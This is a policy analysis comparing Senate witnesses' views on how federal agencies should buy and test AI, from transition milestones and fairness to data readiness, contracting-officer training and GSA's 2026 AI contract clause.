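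Transition milestones could also make an agency less likely to drop a weak product. Once an office has agreed to be the buyer and asked for money, its staff have reasons to call the project a success. They have a further reason if the agency judges them by the number of transitions, as Raj's criticism of SBIR implies it should. The vendor can say that it met every deadline. Yet ending a pilot because the software doesn't work keeps the agency from buying it, and the National Academies note that technical failures can save money and redirect research.

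An agency could reduce this danger by using Raj's testing proposals to make each transition milestone depend on a test. In the invented airstrip example, the office might request funding only if the model finds at least 18 of 20 airstrips in hidden images and analysts can check its detections in under 20 hours. If the model fails, the company gets a fixed time to improve it or the contract ends. Roberts told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that contracts should let the government pull out of projects that aren't working.

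A product can pass such a test and still be worse than a competitor's. The agency could invite other companies to take the same test before it commits to a program of record, but this would weaken the sole-source rule that Raj valued and bring back some of the delay. Or it could invite them only if the first company misses its target or asks for a much higher price.

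## Where Raj agreed and disagreed with senators and the other witnesses

An agency could use the tests Raj proposed to find out whether a product does the job, but not whether AI should do that job or who suffers when the product makes a mistake. Other witnesses cared more about those last two questions. Senators put most questions to one person at a time, so the other witnesses rarely argued with Raj directly, and the differences lie mainly in what each witness wanted done first.

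| Witness | What a buyer should demand | Main obstacle | What purchasing can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj | Good results on the agency's own task and data | Unprepared data and contracts without retraining | AI that works for government missions |
| Ghani | Explicit values, fair outcomes and community involvement | Poorly defined problems | Vendors who answer for their systems' effects |
| Li | Disclosure of data and risks | Too little public research and talent | Norms for the whole field |
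| Roberts | Value to users, and responsible use as a ground for award | Untrained contracting officers | Delivery of industry's inventions to government users |
| Shellenberger | Transparent tools that users control | Secrecy and weak oversight | Content filters in users' hands |

### What a buyer should demand

Ghani agreed with Raj that agencies often measure the wrong thing. He had worked with police departments on software meant to identify officers likely to use unjustified force. In their requests for proposals, the departments asked about uptime and whether people could log in, but not whether the software reduced police shootings.

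Ghani went further than Raj on how an agency should choose its goal. In written testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he described a system that matches unemployed people with training programs. If the agency asks only for efficiency, the software may leave out people who are harder or more expensive to help. Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, such as a lender's software refusing a person who would have repaid or approving one who won't. If the buyer doesn't decide this, the developer will. Ghani wanted policymakers and the people affected to help decide.

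In her written statement, Raj (2023) did not discuss fairness, bias or people's rights, and she mentioned privacy only as a limit on the use of government data. She came closest to these subjects when Lankford complained that nobody had given him a good definition of responsible AI. After a long pause, Raj answered first, saying it was about "equal protections of the American people" and making sure that everyone could benefit equally.

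An agency could not put that answer into a contract as it stands. Suppose benefits software is right about 90 percent of claims in both cities and rural areas, but most of its errors in cities approve false claims, while most of its errors in rural areas deny honest ones. The software would do more harm to honest claimants in rural areas. Ghani's point is that the agency has to say which kind of equality it wants.

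Raj's testing methods could still help, because scoring a loan model for each income group takes the same arithmetic as scoring a wildfire model separately on forests and suburbs. Li told the senators that credit tools are less accurate for low-income minority groups because their credit histories contain less data. This lack of data resembles the missing suburbs in CrowdAI's training data. Better data might reduce the errors, but a lender would still have to decide how to weigh a wrongful refusal against a default.

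Raj and Ghani differed partly because they knew different kinds of work. Ghani's examples were in health, schools, policing and employment, where an agency can ask the people affected what they think. CrowdAI's customers looked for drug traffickers' airstrips and monitored foreign airfields. They could not have consulted the traffickers, but firefighters and residents could have said which mistakes on a wildfire map would be most dangerous.

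Li wanted vendors to disclose how they collected and labeled their data, what risks their systems posed and how they reduced those risks. This would help an official who can't tell whether a company built its model or downloaded it. But a full account of a model's training can't show how well it will perform on an agency's task. Li compared AI to Tylenol, which she trusts because the government has regulated it, even though she can't explain how it works. By that reasoning, a good trial may reassure a buyer more than an explanation of the model.

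Blumenthal asked about a legal duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when AI is making decisions about them. He was concerned about private Medicare Advantage insurers using AI to refuse coverage. All five witnesses were supportive. Raj called such rules "common sense measures" and said she did not want to stifle innovation, but she offered no detail. Ghani wanted people to have recourse as well as disclosure. Banks must explain why they refused a loan, and he thought purchasing rules were the perfect way to impose a similar duty on AI vendors.

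Roberts had already tried to make responsible use a condition of winning and completing a contract. He wrote that vague terms leave the vendor with no meaningful duty, while very strict ones scare companies away, which he thought might be worse. He told Peters that most of the JAIC's projects carried little ethical risk, with health and warfighting among the exceptions. His approach would save the strictest conditions for those exceptions. This is practical if officials look carefully before calling a project low-risk. A wildfire map, for example, may seem harmless but be less accurate in some neighborhoods than in others.

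### Whether agencies can share the same requirements

Peters asked whether agencies could use one set of contract requirements. Ghani estimated, without measurements to support the figures, that 80 percent of the requirements could be standard and 20 percent would depend on the use. In his division, every agency can ask how the vendor built a system, whom it works for, whom it fails and whether the agency can get its data out, but the values have to come from the particular program.

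Ghani's written template also included questions about how long the vendor had tried the system and how it compared with the people making the decisions now. Raj's proposals lacked that comparison, and they need it. A model that misses one in ten targets may be a poor purchase if analysts miss one in twenty, but a good one if they miss one in three.

Raj instead suggested to Peters starting with the data agencies already had, choosing easy tasks that the data could support and noting which tasks needed more guardrails. She said that standards not tied to specific uses and missions would lead to "misalignment." That is consistent with her written call for government-wide testing standards if those standards cover only how agencies test, a distinction close to the one Ghani made.

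Raj's written and spoken advice about where agencies should begin is harder to reconcile. In writing, she told them to rank their missions by priority and then prepare data for the most important ones. At the hearing, she started with the data they already had. That data reflects what an agency has chosen to record. A benefits agency has files on people who applied and perhaps nothing on eligible people who didn't, so it would find fraud checks easier to automate than outreach. Ghani would have the agency choose the problem first and then ask whether AI should be part of the solution. Raj's spoken advice is better suited to a quick first project. Roberts gave Senator Maggie Hassan similar advice, to start with something small, narrow and low-risk.

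Hassan also asked Roberts about a central program for checking AI products, modeled on FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for all federal agencies. He thought it would help, although security approvals had been a challenge for the JAIC's own projects. A central office can check a product's security and documents once for every agency, but Raj's argument about domain shift suggests that a good score on the office's own images is weak evidence of how well the product will handle the California Air National Guard's drone video.

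### Data, skills or research

Raj thought agencies were held back mainly by unprepared data and badly designed contracts. Roberts blamed a lack of skill among the people who write the contracts. He wrote that the government buys AI rather than making it, so it should look mainly for skilled buyers rather than programmers. He wanted mandatory training for the whole acquisition workforce, including new interns. The AI Training Act covered the technology and its risks, but he thought officials also needed to understand the AI market and how to write contracts for intellectual property, responsible use and work in short stages.

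Roberts also wanted civilian agencies to have the same contracting options as the Defense Department. These included several kinds of public-private partnership and "other transactions," which are agreements outside the usual acquisition regulations. He ranked this request below training because an unskilled official would not know how to use the options. GAO has since found that agencies sometimes used agreements outside the acquisition regulations to develop more advanced AI, and that some bought AI as a continuing service, much as Raj recommended.

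Raj's own experience supports Roberts here, since CrowdAI and its customer wrote retraining into the wildfire contract under existing rules. Roberts told Senator Jacky Rosen that the regulations also allowed modular contracting, in which an agency buys a system in stages, but that officials underused it. If the rules already permit much of what Raj wanted, training contracting officers may achieve more than new rules. Training can't replace data, though, because even the most skilled officer can't test a model without examples of the task.

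Raj wrote that AI education and procurement training mattered most for increasing the government's use of AI. When Rosen asked how to make use of talent from universities and industry, Raj praised the Air Force's AI Accelerator at MIT, where officers and enlisted airmen work with faculty and students. She liked that leaders at every level took part in its workshops, but said a single workshop was not enough because even specialists struggled to keep up. Ghani also wanted people to learn by working on real problems with real data. He warned that such programs are expensive and that online courses can't replace them.

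Li focused on where the government's AI experts would come from. In her testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, she counted 32 significant AI breakthroughs in the previous year, of which three came from universities and none from government labs. She backed the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers computing power and data. Without public investment, she argued, the government would lack people able to regulate AI or buy it well. Her argument is plausible over a decade, but a new research center would not help officials who have to compare bids next month.

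Several witnesses recommended measures close to their own work. CrowdAI sold models that needed retraining. Li's institute at Stanford had prepared a government course under the AI Training Act, and Ghani's university also trained officials. This helps explain why each saw a different shortage, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Peters later asked how the government could protect the data it uses to train and test AI. Roberts, who worried that too much protection could stop a project, wanted privacy and security specialists involved from the planning stage. Raj drew on CrowdAI's experience as a small vendor. The company's government data had all been unclassified, according to the transcript from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, but CrowdAI later worked with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to prepare for more sensitive material. She said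 small companies selling to both government and private customers must meet the privacy rules that large companies already follow.

Raj then said that quantitative and qualitative testing would keep companies of every size attentive to privacy and ethics, because overall statistics can hide problems. Such testing can reveal hidden accuracy problems, but a model can pass every accuracy test while its vendor stores the agency's records carelessly, which only a separate security inspection would find.

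### Whether purchasing can govern AI

Peters had called the hearing partly because he thought federal purchasing could shape private industry. Li agreed and wrote that purchasing could set norms in "a more immediate and direct way" than any future regulation from that Congress. Raj claimed only that with better contracts and tests, the government would get AI that worked.

Paul doubted that contracts could restrain the government itself. He said he thought contracting rules were good, but asked how he could oversee a contract when he didn't even know the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His main example was federal officials pressing social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court had just found that some of this pressure probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

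Whoever was right in that dispute, Paul identified a gap in Raj's proposals. If an agency bought software to find lawful posts that officials dislike, excellent data, paid retraining and thorough testing would make the software better at something the agency should not be doing. Ghani's demand for explicit values would at least put the purpose in writing, but a court, Congress or the public would still have to see the document and object.

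Shellenberger similarly argued that the danger lies in who controls AI and how secretly they do it. But in *AI For The People*, Shellenberger (2023) also adapted a suggestion from the Federal Trade Commission that the government use its buying power to give control of content filters to internet users instead of large technology companies. He also wanted Congress to stop funding contractors that advocate wider censorship. He, too, thought federal money could change how AI is used, and he disagreed with Li mainly about whether officials could be trusted to direct it.

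### The General Services Administration's AI clause

A contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 offers a partial test of these views. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, issued the clause as a departure from its existing acquisition rules. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into formal regulations, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

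According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, such as chatbots, AI agents and some office software. It therefore doesn't cover image-recognition software like CrowdAI's unless that software includes such a model. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to every kind of AI.

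The clause is closer to Raj's recommendation on testing than to her other three. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could add its own task to that list. But the clause doesn't require testing, so an agency that never prepares any test data still complies.

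A vendor must report a material change to a model within seven calendar days if the change makes its output more biased, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance. That could alert an agency to a bad new version, but it would not have helped with the California wildfires, where the sensor and the landscape changed while the model stayed the same. The requirement also doesn't pay for retraining.

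The clause mostly aims to protect government data from vendors, whereas Raj wanted agencies to share more of it. The June draft barred contractors from using government data to train models, according to PubKGroup. If applied strictly, the ban would block the retraining Raj wanted, even for a model that only the agency used.

Neither Will nor Wiley describes anything like Raj's milestones for moving small firms into programs of record. One provision caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order, which could protect a small company from ruin. But vendors must report material violations within 72 hours and document how they vet subcontractors, which a company without a legal department will find harder.

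*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft of its AI clause and that Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections. Their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles." CGP (2026), a contractors' coalition, objected that the draft departed from normal commercial practice and did not make clear when a language model had "processed" government data.

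GSA made several concessions. It exempted AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It eased the rules on foreign control for fully open models, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also dropped most of the language on unbiased principles. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritize accuracy and indicate uncertainty.

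That last duty could affect commercial customers, since a company may not want to train a separate model for the government. But private customers also want accurate answers, so it would be hard to show that the clause caused any improvement. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reported no product changes in early October, before the clause became mandatory. So far, the evidence that vendors influenced the clause is stronger than the evidence that it changed their products.

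Li was right that a purchasing rule could arrive before a law. Peters's bill on AI contracts lapsed, and GSA's clause is now in force, though that took three years from the hearing.

Paul had feared that purchasing rules would be too weak to stop officials from pressing companies about speech. With this clause, the purchasing rule itself could become a way to apply that pressure. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, told Will that "ideological" content could mean different things to different people, and that officials might use the term to reject vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording was much better than the drafts but still left officials some room to coerce vendors.

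### What Raj added after the hearing

In a November 2023 article for Federal Times, Raj addressed some of what her written statement had left out. She called for periodic reviews of AI systems against changing missions, privacy and security norms, and "social-ethical constraints." This brought her closer to Ghani, although she did not say what the constraints were, who should set them or what should happen when a system broke them. She also said governments needed to build or acquire the expertise to evaluate AI, a point Roberts had pressed at the hearing.

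The article added support for international frameworks on matters from shared security to ethics. In her statement for a Senate forum that December, Raj (2023) asked more specifically for joint AI research among allies and continued talks on export controls through NATO and AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. She was now speaking for Saab, which has large operations in several allied countries and would benefit from easier cooperation across borders.

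In her December statement, Raj also moved closer to Roberts's position by asking the Defense Department to give units close to operations more freedom to buy their own AI. She cited the Navy's Task Force 59 as a good example. Such units know the mission best, but if each one buys separately, the common testing standards she requested in September become harder to maintain.

Her other new idea was a "data readiness scorecard" for agencies, though she did not explain what it would measure. A useful one might record, for each important task, how much of the data has reliable labels, which sensors and settings it covers, how old it is and whether the agency may legally share it with a vendor. An agency could then see before issuing a solicitation that, for example, it had plenty of data on forest fires but none on suburban ones.
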